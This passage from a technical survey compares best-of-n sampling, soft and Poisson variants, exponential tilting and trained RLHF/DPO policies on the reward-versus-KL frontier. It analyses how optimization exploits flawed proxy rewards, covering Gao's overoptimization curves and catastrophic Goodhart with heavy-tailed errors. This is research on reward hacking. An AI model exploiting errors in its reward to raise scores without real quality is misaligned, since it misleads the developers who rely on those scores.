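The theorem also requires a very large number of samples. For a 1,000-token output, n is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, at 0.1 nats per token, and about 22,000 at 0.01 nats per token. Best-of-64 on an output of that length has a budget of about 0.004 nats per token. The theorem holds the per-token budget fixed as outputs get longer, but the budget of best-of-64 shrinks toward zero.

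Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks that don't depend on long outputs. They generated random distributions p and q over K outcomes, using p as the base distribution and log q as the reward. With more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL of best-of-n from the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

The agreement in these results may be due to the choice of reward, so it may not hold in general. A simple way to generate a random q is to draw each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescale. With many outcomes, q is then nearly proportional to the reward quantile F, so log q is nearly log F plus a constant, which is the exact-match case of Balasundaram and Rameshwar. Rewards with a fat upper tail would give a much larger gap between the methods.

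#### Models with memory

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the limit theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. Those previous tokens form the state of a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They assume that the chain can reach every state from every other, doesn't cycle with a fixed period and starts in its long-run distribution. The reward is a sum of scores for pairs of consecutive states. With n = exp(mδ), the KL of best-of-n from the tilt, divided by m, again goes to zero as m grows.

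The calculation is similar to the memoryless case, but a matrix replaces the single normalizer. Each entry of the matrix is a transition probability multiplied by exp(λ × score). For long outputs, log Z grows at each step by the logarithm of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to λ is the tilted model's reward per step. The tilted model is also a Markov chain, and its transition probabilities are nearly constant until close to the end of the output, where they can change.

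This removes the least realistic assumption, but the limit is still far from practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a memory of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, and no real output is long enough to show the chain's long-run behaviour. Requiring an additive reward is also restrictive. It allows repetition penalties, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar give as an example, but not a check on the final answer to a maths problem or an overall judgment of an essay.

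### Samplers designed to approach the tilt

Best-of-n always returns the top sample. Verdun and colleagues propose soft best-of-n, which draws n base samples and returns sample i with probability

exp(λ·r_i) / [ exp(λ·r_1) + … + exp(λ·r_n) ].

With n fixed, λ = 0 gives the base model and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilt of strength λ as n grows.

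In the toy model with two equally likely outputs and λ = log 3, the tilt returns A 75% of the time. Soft best-of-two returns A only 62.5% of the time, because the choice makes no difference when both draws are the same. This rises to 69.4% at n = 4 and 72.4% at n = 8.

Equivalently, the method adds independent Gumbel noise to each λ·r_i and picks the candidate with the largest sum. *ExpBoN* (2026) uses exponentially distributed noise instead, which gives another soft version of best-of-n.

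#### How many samples soft best-of-n needs

Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(tilt || soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + C²/n),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(λ·r) over base samples, divided by its mean. This KL puts the tilt first, the reverse of the order in the lemma of Yang and colleagues.

For small C²/n the bound falls like 1/n, but in the toy model the KL itself falls faster. It drops from 0.0077 nats at n = 4 to 0.0017 at n = 8, a factor of 4.6 for a doubling of n. This contradicts the argument by Verdun and colleagues that the KL can't fall faster than the bound. The KL generally falls faster because soft best-of-n misses each output's target probability by a fraction of order 1/n, and for small errors KL depends on their square. The bound is therefore valid but becomes loose for large n. At n = 8 in the toy model it is 0.031 nats, about 18 times the true KL.

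The guarantee weakens quickly as the tilt gets stronger. For rewards between 0 and 1, it ensures a KL of at most ε when λ is at most log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.1, this covers λ up to 2.0 for 16 samples and 6.0 for 1,000. For normal rewards, C² is exp(2·KL) − 1, where KL is the tilt's divergence from the base. A divergence of 1.835 nats gives C² = 38, so 16 samples are too few for a useful guarantee.

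The same problem appears in the limit of large λ, where soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, as analysed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). In this limit, C² approaches 1/p_top − 1, where p_top is the base model's probability of producing a top-scoring output, so n has to be well above 1/p_top. For any λ, soft best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as under the base model, the same cap as for best-of-n.

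#### Selecting whole outputs or single tokens

The guarantee requires far more samples for long outputs. With independent tokens and an additive reward, 1 + C² for the whole output is the product of the same quantity for each token. If each token has a C² of 0.01, a 1,000-token output has a C² of about 21,000, so the guarantee requires more than about 21,000 samples.

Verdun and colleagues make the same point for ordinary best-of-n. If each token scores between 0 and 1 and the reward is the average score, the reward varies little between long outputs. The chance that an output of m tokens beats the expected reward by ε is at most exp(−2mε²), so improving the reward by 0.1 with 1,000-token outputs takes on the order of e²⁰ samples, about 500 million.

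Applying best-of-n to each token separately avoids this problem. If half the base model's tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, picking the better of two candidates at every position raises the average score per token from 0.5 to 0.75, regardless of the response's length. But this method requires a meaningful score for each token, and running a reward model at every step can take too much compute.

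#### Best-of-Poisson

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) change the number of samples instead of the selection rule. Their best-of-Poisson method draws a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates N + 1 base samples and returns the best. The extra sample ensures there is a response to return when N = 0.

For continuous rewards we can find the distribution by averaging the best-of-n density, n·Fⁿ⁻¹, over the random number of samples. The average of (N+1)·F^N is

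(μF + 1)·exp(μ(F − 1)).

Averaging over a Poisson-distributed n turns the power of F into an exponential, so the result resembles the quantile tilt with an extra factor linear in F. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the quantile tilt with the same win rate. For best-of-two, the gap is about 0.020 nats.

Most of best-of-Poisson's improvement over best-of-n comes from how it treats the worst outputs. With probability exp(−μ) it draws a single sample and returns it regardless of quality, so it keeps some low-ranked outputs, as the quantile tilt does, whereas best-of-n with n ≥ 2 almost eliminates them. In the three-answer model, best-of-Poisson with μ = 3.71 has the same KL as best-of-four and returns the answers with probabilities 0.022, 0.599 and 0.379. Its win rate is 0.723, compared with 0.717 for best-of-four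 and 0.724 for the quantile tilt, but it needs 4.7 samples on average instead of 4.

Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-Poisson as an approximation to KL-penalized training at inference time, which is accurate only when the training reward is uniformly distributed under the base model. They argue that this assumption loses little generality because one can always convert rewards to quantiles, but the conversion changes the objective. Best-of-Poisson depends only on rankings, so it approximates the tilt by the quantile, whatever the original scores were. It closes a gap that was already under one percentage point of win rate. The larger gap for fat-tailed rewards remains, because best-of-Poisson selects the same way whether the top score is 10 or 3. Soft best-of-n uses the raw scores, so it can approach the reward tilt if n is large enough.

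### Dividing KL among prompts

The comparisons so far concern a single prompt. Across many prompts, a tilt with one shared λ has a larger KL divergence on prompts where rewards vary more. Best-of-n with a fixed n has almost the same KL divergence on every prompt, except where a few outputs, or outputs with tied scores, have most of the probability.

If two equally common prompts have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations σ = 1 and σ = 3, and the KL divergence is limited to an average of one nat, the shared tilt has λ = 0.632. Its KL divergence on each prompt is λ²σ²/2, which is 0.2 nats for the first and 1.8 for the second. The mean reward rises by 0.63 on the first prompt and 5.69 on the second, an average of 3.16.

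If the KL is split equally, each prompt gets one nat. The most any policy can then gain is σ·√2 on each prompt, which is 1.41 on the first and 4.24 on the second, for an average of 2.83. At that point, a small increase in KL would add three times as much reward on the second prompt as on the first, so moving some KL from the first prompt to the second would raise the average.

Best-of-n does somewhat worse than this ceiling because it also has the shape gap described above. Best-of-six, with a KL of 0.96 nats, gains 2.53 on average. Choosing n separately for each prompt recovers much of the difference. Using best-of-two on the first prompt and best-of-16 on the second gains 2.93 on average at 1.01 nats, but draws an average of nine samples per prompt instead of six. A system would have to estimate the spread of rewards on each prompt before choosing n.

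The unequal division of KL across prompts is an advantage if a one-unit difference in reward represents the same benefit on every prompt, because the shared tilt then puts more KL on the prompts with more to gain. If the reward model's scores merely spread out more on some prompts, perhaps because it is noisier there, the extra KL has no benefit.

For a given average KL, win rate is highest when every prompt has the same KL. Gui and colleagues show that, with continuous rewards, the highest win rate at a given KL is the same function on every prompt. Each additional nat adds less than the one before, so moving KL from one prompt to another, starting from an equal division, lowers win rate on the first more than it raises it on the second. Best-of-n divides KL equally across prompts, which reduces its average reward but partly explains why its win rate is so close to optimal.

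## Why trained policies miss the reward-versus-KL frontier

At a given average KL, no policy can get a higher average reward than the exponential tilt of that reward. In most experiments, best-of-n does better than trained policies on plots of reward against KL, even though the tilt is the optimum of the KL-penalized training objective and best-of-n matches it only for one shape of reward distribution.

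### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement in 2022. Their prompts were written instructions like those OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and their initial policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers. As described earlier, a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model provided labels in place of people, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

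They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They measured how the gold reward changed as the KL from the initial policy grew.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the equation for its best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats by the usual formula. It then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the equation's fit between 6 and 10 nats is a real prediction.

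One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and clean trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

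### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold reward follows

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. (They call these coefficients α and β, but here β is the KL penalty.) Both coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a works for every proxy size, and only b has to change.

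Both curves rise, peak and then fall as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the gain is gone at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the formulas hold at such large KL, gold reward falls more slowly under reinforcement learning, even when KL is measured as a multiple of its value at the peak.

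The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for small d, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to have variance 1. If it is also sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the square-root bound means no policy can gain more than 1.41·d. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse.

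They also use the formula to estimate the benefit of training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the values of d add up across rounds, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. They did not test this prediction.

### The result depends on the horizontal axis

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows only as log n. Each reinforcement learning step modifies the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

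The trained policies gained less reward per nat of KL than an ideal tilt would. Quadratic growth in KL does not by itself make a method inefficient, because an ideal tilt can show it too. For normally distributed rewards, the tilt's KL is λ²σ²/2, while its reward grows in proportion to λ.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had less gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak. It took more KL to reach that peak, so best-of-n was the better choice for someone who wanted to stay close to the initial policy.

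### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement learning runs. In separate runs, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. As the theory of exponential tilting predicts, the penalty raised the proxy reward attained at a given KL.

At any given KL, runs with different penalties had about the same gold reward, so the additional proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward. A penalty made the KL level off during training, and the gold reward levelled off with it. The penalty thus had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping, where an unpenalized run is ended once it reaches that KL.

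PPO complicates this comparison because it already discourages each update from moving far from the most recent policy. This slows the growth of KL from the initial policy even when the explicit penalty is zero. Gao and colleagues don't know why this implicit penalty seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one, and they warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

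### Why these results don't contradict the theorem

The theorem guarantees that the tilt by the proxy has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL, but it guarantees nothing about gold reward. If the proxy is wrong about the highest-scoring outputs, a policy that produces them less often can have a higher gold reward at the same KL, so best-of-n could beat even a perfect tilt by the proxy on gold reward.

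The main runs also had no KL penalty, so their optimum was to always return a highest-scoring output rather than to match a tilt. The points on the reinforcement learning curve are snapshots of policies moving toward that optimum, and nothing in the training makes a snapshot resemble the tilt with the same KL. In the simple case described earlier, gradient steps even increase the odds between equally good outputs, which a tilt leaves unchanged.

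#### KL that brings no reward

Training can also change the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. In the toy model with outputs A and B, suppose each answer is also in a formal or a casual style, with equal probability, and style has no effect on the reward. A policy that returns A three times in four and keeps the mix of styles has a KL of 0.131 nats. If training also makes every answer formal, the KL rises by log 2 to 0.824 nats, but the average reward is still 0.75. At that KL, the frontier is already at its maximum reward of 1.

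Best-of-n does not add KL in this way, because outputs with the same score keep the odds they had under the base model.

Small changes in token probabilities add up over long outputs. Moving a 50:50 choice between two tokens to 57:43 has a KL of about 0.01 nats, so a similar shift at each of 500 tokens adds up to about 5 nats, the same as for best-of-400. Response length, for example, drifts in practice, even in models trained to imitate best-of-n.

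#### One network for every prompt

Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, but a trained network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that raises the reward on one prompt can also change the outputs on another where there is no reward to gain.

Suppose the toy model answers two equally common prompts. On the first, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. On the second, both have reward 0.5. If the network cannot distinguish the prompts and returns A 75% of the time on both, its average KL is 0.131 nats and its average gain is 0.125. With the same average KL, the tilt would leave the second prompt's distribution unchanged and return A about 84% of the time on the first, for an average gain of 0.17. Best-of-two also gains 0.125 but has half the network's KL, because it chooses at random between tied outputs on the second prompt.

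A network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the best-of-n distribution need not belong to the family of distributions a given network can produce, so best-of-n can reach distributions that a network of limited capacity cannot. Training may also stop long before the objective reaches its maximum.

The way KL was measured does not explain the gap, because the formula that Gao and colleagues used can only overstate the KL of best-of-n. If anything, their plots understate its advantage over trained policies.

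### Trained policies against a computed frontier

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple measured how far trained policies are from the frontier for the reward they optimized, which Gao's plots of gold reward cannot show. They calculated the frontier by reweighting 10,000 base samples per prompt, then compared it with best-of-n, PPO and GRPO on two tasks. In the first, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and in the second, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts.

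The table gives each method's highest reward gain within the KL range of the computed frontier, which extends to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summaries.

| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Computed frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The best trained policies achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain on safety. On summaries, GRPO achieved 73% and PPO 55%, though the PPO figure comes from a noisy run that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left out of their main plot. These maxima may occur at different KLs, but in the plots both algorithms are well below the frontier at every KL, while best-of-n is on it or close to it. The flawed proxy can't be the cause of the gap, because the vertical axis shows the same reward that training optimized.

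Best-of-n and the frontier have to meet at the highest KL whatever the reward, because reweighting there puts nearly all the weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, and best-of-10,000 also returns the best of 10,000 samples. Their agreement at lower KL is more informative, because best-of-n falls well short of the exponential tilt when rewards have a fat upper tail. The close match there suggests that neither of these reward models produced such a tail.

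Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation, but their own runs suggest that much of the gap depends on training settings. On the safety task, the highest gain per run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across 13 PPO runs. On summaries, five GRPO runs with the same listed settings had gains between 0.249 and 0.277, so part of the variation is noise. The lowest GRPO gain, 0.175, came from the run with almost no penalty (β = 0.00001), and the highest came from a run with β = 0.07. These two runs also differed in the number of samples per prompt, but the direction of the difference agrees with Gao's finding that a penalty raises the optimized reward at a given KL. None of the runs came close to the frontier, which is good evidence of a shortfall, but better training might still remove most of it.

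Different reinforcement learning algorithms can fall short by similar amounts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduces the KLQ algorithm and compares it with PPO on Reddit summaries and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Across a range of KL penalties, the two algorithms had nearly the same curve of reward against KL, and most of the differences looked like noise. This agreement doesn't show that either algorithm is near the frontier, since both curves could lie below it.

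### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but their gains still peak and decline as KL grows. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in log-ratios. For each combination they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

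The win rate rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, it often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data, then fell as KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO kept KL lower for a given β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline in win rate.

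Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. However, a quadratic function of d, which is the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of Gao's two formulas describes these methods better.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss, which under-constrains the policy. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Making both responses ten times less likely would not change the loss, but the lost probability would go to other outputs, possibly ones that nobody has compared. DPO's ideal solution is the tilt only if the training data determines the difference in log-ratio between every pair of outputs, and a finite dataset covers only a tiny fraction of those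 pairs.

In DPO training, even the preferred responses often become less likely than under the base model. Some of this drop is unavoidable. Developers usually train the base model on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio over samples from the base is −KL(base || policy), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the base. In the experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell and got worse only after it passed a certain point.

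Some of the movement was toward longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in the log-ratio in small models and in models with a small KL budget. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not prevent the decline in win rate.

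Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relationship with either of the usual training statistics, the loss and the accuracy with which a model's log-ratios predicted people's choices.

### A generator trained to match the tilt

A 2026 experiment separates the network's limits from the other causes. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* trains a small language model to write molecules as text strings. A separate network turns each molecule into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, the language model receives a noisy copy of each molecule's embedding and learns to predict the molecule from it.

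By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a noisy embedding multiplies each molecule's base probability by the probability that noise would turn its embedding into the observed one, up to normalization. For Gaussian noise and embeddings of constant length, this factor is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of the entries in the molecule's embedding. An ideal generator would therefore sample exactly from the base distribution tilted by any reward that is such a weighted sum, with the conditioning input setting the reward and its strength. No training run has to search for high reward, so training can't exploit a proxy and there is no penalty to choose.

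The real generator got about halfway to the exact tilt. The experiment covered six properties, such as molecular weight, with tilt strength in units of 1 / (standard deviation of the predicted property). At strengths up to 1.5, the generator shifted the average predicted property 50% to 54% as far as the exact tilt would. At all strengths, its KL from the exact tilt was 51% to 56% of the untilted model's.

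At strengths of 1.5 and above, best-of-n from the untilted model had a better tradeoff between reward and KL than the generator. The median n needed to match the generator's change in the predicted property was 8 at a strength of 2 and 58 at a strength of 5. By the usual formula, the KL of best-of-n is at most 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.08 nats for n = 58, in each case below the generator's KL from the untilted model. However, the generator needs only one sample per output, while best-of-n needs n.

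The conditioning inputs are one likely reason for the shortfall. In training, each noisy embedding pointed roughly toward the embedding of a real molecule. The inputs used to request a tilt were nearly orthogonal to every training embedding, so the generator had to extrapolate even for weak tilts.

A trained model can do better than this. The same paper applies the idea to an image generator that produces an image and its embedding together, shifting the generator's inputs to raise the aesthetic score of its images. At moderate strengths, the images matched estimates of the exact tilt in average score and realism, though this does not prove that the whole distributions match. The generator also matched the average score of best-of-16 using a single sample and one-sixteenth of the computing time.

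### What KL can compare

A second experiment, in which Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter policy, supports the view that KL measures optimization within a single method. This policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A developer who knows the KL at which gold reward peaks for one policy could therefore use it as a guide for a larger one, if the proxy and the training method stay the same.

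The molecule experiment gives an extreme example of two methods with the same KL but very different amounts of optimization. With its conditioning input set to zero, meaning no tilt, the generator had a KL of 3.75 nats from an unconditional model trained on the same molecules in the same order. Best-of-115 has the same KL by the usual formula, but it selects strongly for a property, while the generator had not been optimized toward any.

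No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n at matched KL on a recent language model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two models from 2023. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used newer models, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, but they compared best-of-n only with a tilt estimated by reweighting samples and left policy training to future work. Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty, so their policies would not be expected to lie on the frontier even if training converged.

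## What each method does with a flawed reward

Any learned reward overrates some outputs. Best-of-n and the exponential tilt both return these outputs more often than the base model does. The increase depends on how the outputs rank by reward under best-of-n, and on how much the reward overrates them under the tilt.

### Overrated outputs

Suppose 99% of the base model's outputs are fine, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0. The other 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1, but the proxy gives them a positive score g. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever its n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. At n = 69 this is 50%, however small or large g is. The tilt returns a bad output with probability

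0.01·exp(λg) / (0.99 + 0.01·exp(λg)).

At λ = 4.6, this is 1.6% for g = 0.1, 50% for g = 1 and almost 100% for g = 10. The tilt is therefore less affected than best-of-n by small errors but more affected by large ones.

Best-of-n is unaffected by the size of g here only because all the fine outputs have the same score. This is realistic when a checker can only pass or fail an answer, or when most answers to a simple question are equally good. When the scores of fine outputs vary, a small overestimate changes few rankings. The last two columns of the table cover that case. Fine and bad outputs there both have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and the bad ones average g higher. With no bad outputs, best-of-69 would have a KL of 3.25 nats, and the tilt would have the same KL at λ = 2.55.

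| Margin g | Best-of-69, fine outputs tied | Tilt at λ = 4.6, fine outputs tied | Best-of-69, scores vary | Tilt at λ = 2.55, scores vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | over 99.9% | 39% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |

A reward error much smaller than the ordinary spread of scores does little harm under either method. An error of three standard deviations makes bad outputs dominate the tilted distribution but not best-of-69, which can return a bad output only if one is among its 69 samples.

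*How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a similar model and points out that the proxy looks accurate on base samples. The proxy's mean squared error is 0.01·(1+g)², which is 0.012 at g = 0.1 and 1.21 at g = 10. The second error is about a hundred times the first, yet best-of-69 does equally badly with both proxies when the fine outputs are tied. Both proxies misorder about 2% of pairs, so they score the same on the ranking measure that Sriraman and Block recommend. That measure reflects the risk under best-of-n but misses the difference between the proxies that matters for the tilt.

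### Heavy-tailed errors

The tilt does worst when the proxy has no practical upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies with heavy-tailed scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. The average of exp(λ·r) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum.

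If base rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy provably has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL below any chosen level. One such policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Those outputs add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the base probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

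For example, suppose an output from the base model scores above x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. Giving outputs that score above 1,000 a total probability of 1% raises the average by 15, at a KL of 0.15 nats. Giving outputs that score above a million a total probability of 1 in 100,000 also raises the average by 15, at a KL of 0.0003 nats. Best-of-1,000 raises the average by only 12, at a KL of up to 5.9 nats. Here the cap on how much best-of-n can raise any output's probability protects against the flawed reward.

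The same construction works for a language model because its reward depends only on the finished text. We can reweight whole outputs by their scores and compute the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the base model's average as the KL goes to zero. A heavy-tailed error in the proxy therefore allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

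The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and KL would more likely both grow without limit, so true reward could grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, or a penalty that developers keep adjusting to hold KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a fixed budget, making rare exploits more extreme raises proxy reward without increasing KL.

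#### Independent errors

If the error X is independent of the true reward V and both have light enough tails, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V itself would, because the weight exp(λ·(V+X)) equals exp(λV)·exp(λX). The only loss is the extra KL that goes to raising X. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, raising the average of V by 1 takes a KL of 1 nat, compared with 0.5 when tilting by V. Kwa and colleagues conclude that with independent light-tailed errors, a true reward with no upper limit grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

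Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that averages zero at every quality level isn't enough. In one of their counterexamples, true reward is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scorers are then nearly all middling outputs with lucky noise. As the threshold for acceptance rises, their average true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the noisy outputs the better ones still pass more often.)

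Selection also fails if the error is heavy-tailed enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true reward returns to the base model's as we condition on higher and higher proxy scores. Best-of-n approximates conditioning on the top 1/n of scores, so its average true reward should also return to the base model's as n grows.

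#### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

A reward model with a finite context has finitely many inputs, so strictly speaking its scores cannot have a heavy tail. In practice, it matters whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama-2-7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random token sequences had a tail fatter than normal, and Kwa and colleagues call this result ambiguous.

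They then searched directly for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Returning it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and produce a KL of 13.35 nats, which is very large for so small a gain.

This is decent evidence that best-of-n won't encounter a heavy tail in these models, because 16,000 samples cover roughly the range best-of-n can reach. It is weaker evidence about training, which can raise the probability of outputs too rare to appear in any sample. Both reward models also date from 2023 or 2024. Light tails do not prevent overoptimization, either. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao's gold reward fell because the proxy's errors, even if light-tailed, depended on true quality.

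### Why best-of-n can fall short for every n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also use the OpenAssistant model. They study how much true reward best-of-n must lose when it selects with an imperfect proxy. They measure the proxy's root-mean-square error over base samples, ε, and a policy's regret, the amount by which its average true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy.

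How well a method can do depends on how well the base model covers the comparison policy. Let C be the average, over the comparison policy's outputs, of the ratio between each output's probability under that policy and its probability under the base model. If the comparison policy is the base model conditioned on being correct, and the base model is correct 5% of the time, C is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²) on some problem. With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.056.

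For best-of-n, the regret is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly like C/n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The other is √(n·ε²), which bounds the average error over the returned outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so their mean squared error is at most n·ε². In the example with overrated outputs, at g = 0.1 and n = 69, the bound on the average error is 0.91 and the actual loss is 0.5.

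Balancing the terms gives n proportional to ε^(−2/3) and regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the best guarantee for best-of-n, even with a perfectly chosen n. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the lower limit on regret for all methods falls by a factor of 10, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves by a factor of only about 4.6.

Best-of-n has trouble with comparison policies that make a few rare outputs much more likely while C stays small. It needs a large n to imitate them, which also raises the chance of picking an overrated output. If the largest probability ratio is close to C, best-of-n is near-optimal with the right n. This is the case when the reward only marks answers right or wrong and the comparison policy is the base model conditioned on correctness, because every correct answer then has the same ratio.

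Huang and colleagues cite their earlier proof that the exponential tilt can also miss the best possible guarantee, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. They replace the KL penalty with one on the χ² divergence, which is ½·(C − 1) for the policy's own C. A policy's average error is at most √(C·ε²), so this penalty directly limits the damage from proxy errors. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies base probabilities by a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero, instead of an exponential one. Their method, called inference-time pessimism, samples from this distribution by accepting or rejecting base samples. More samples improve the approximation without strengthening the selection, which a separate setting controls.

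They compared it with best-of-8,192 on benchmarks with checkable answers. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the base model, Mistral-7B, on school maths (GSM8K) and harder competition maths (MATH).

| Benchmark and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OpenAssistant 1.4B | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH, OpenAssistant 1.4B | −20.1% | +10.3% |
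| MATH, ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the small reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection, even though that model's scores had looked light-tailed. With the better reward model, best-of-n came out ahead. Huang and colleagues tuned the strength of their own method but kept n at 8,192, so the first and third rows partly reflect the harm from not tuning n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is tuned, which fits their theory for right-or-wrong rewards.

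#### Bounds for soft selection

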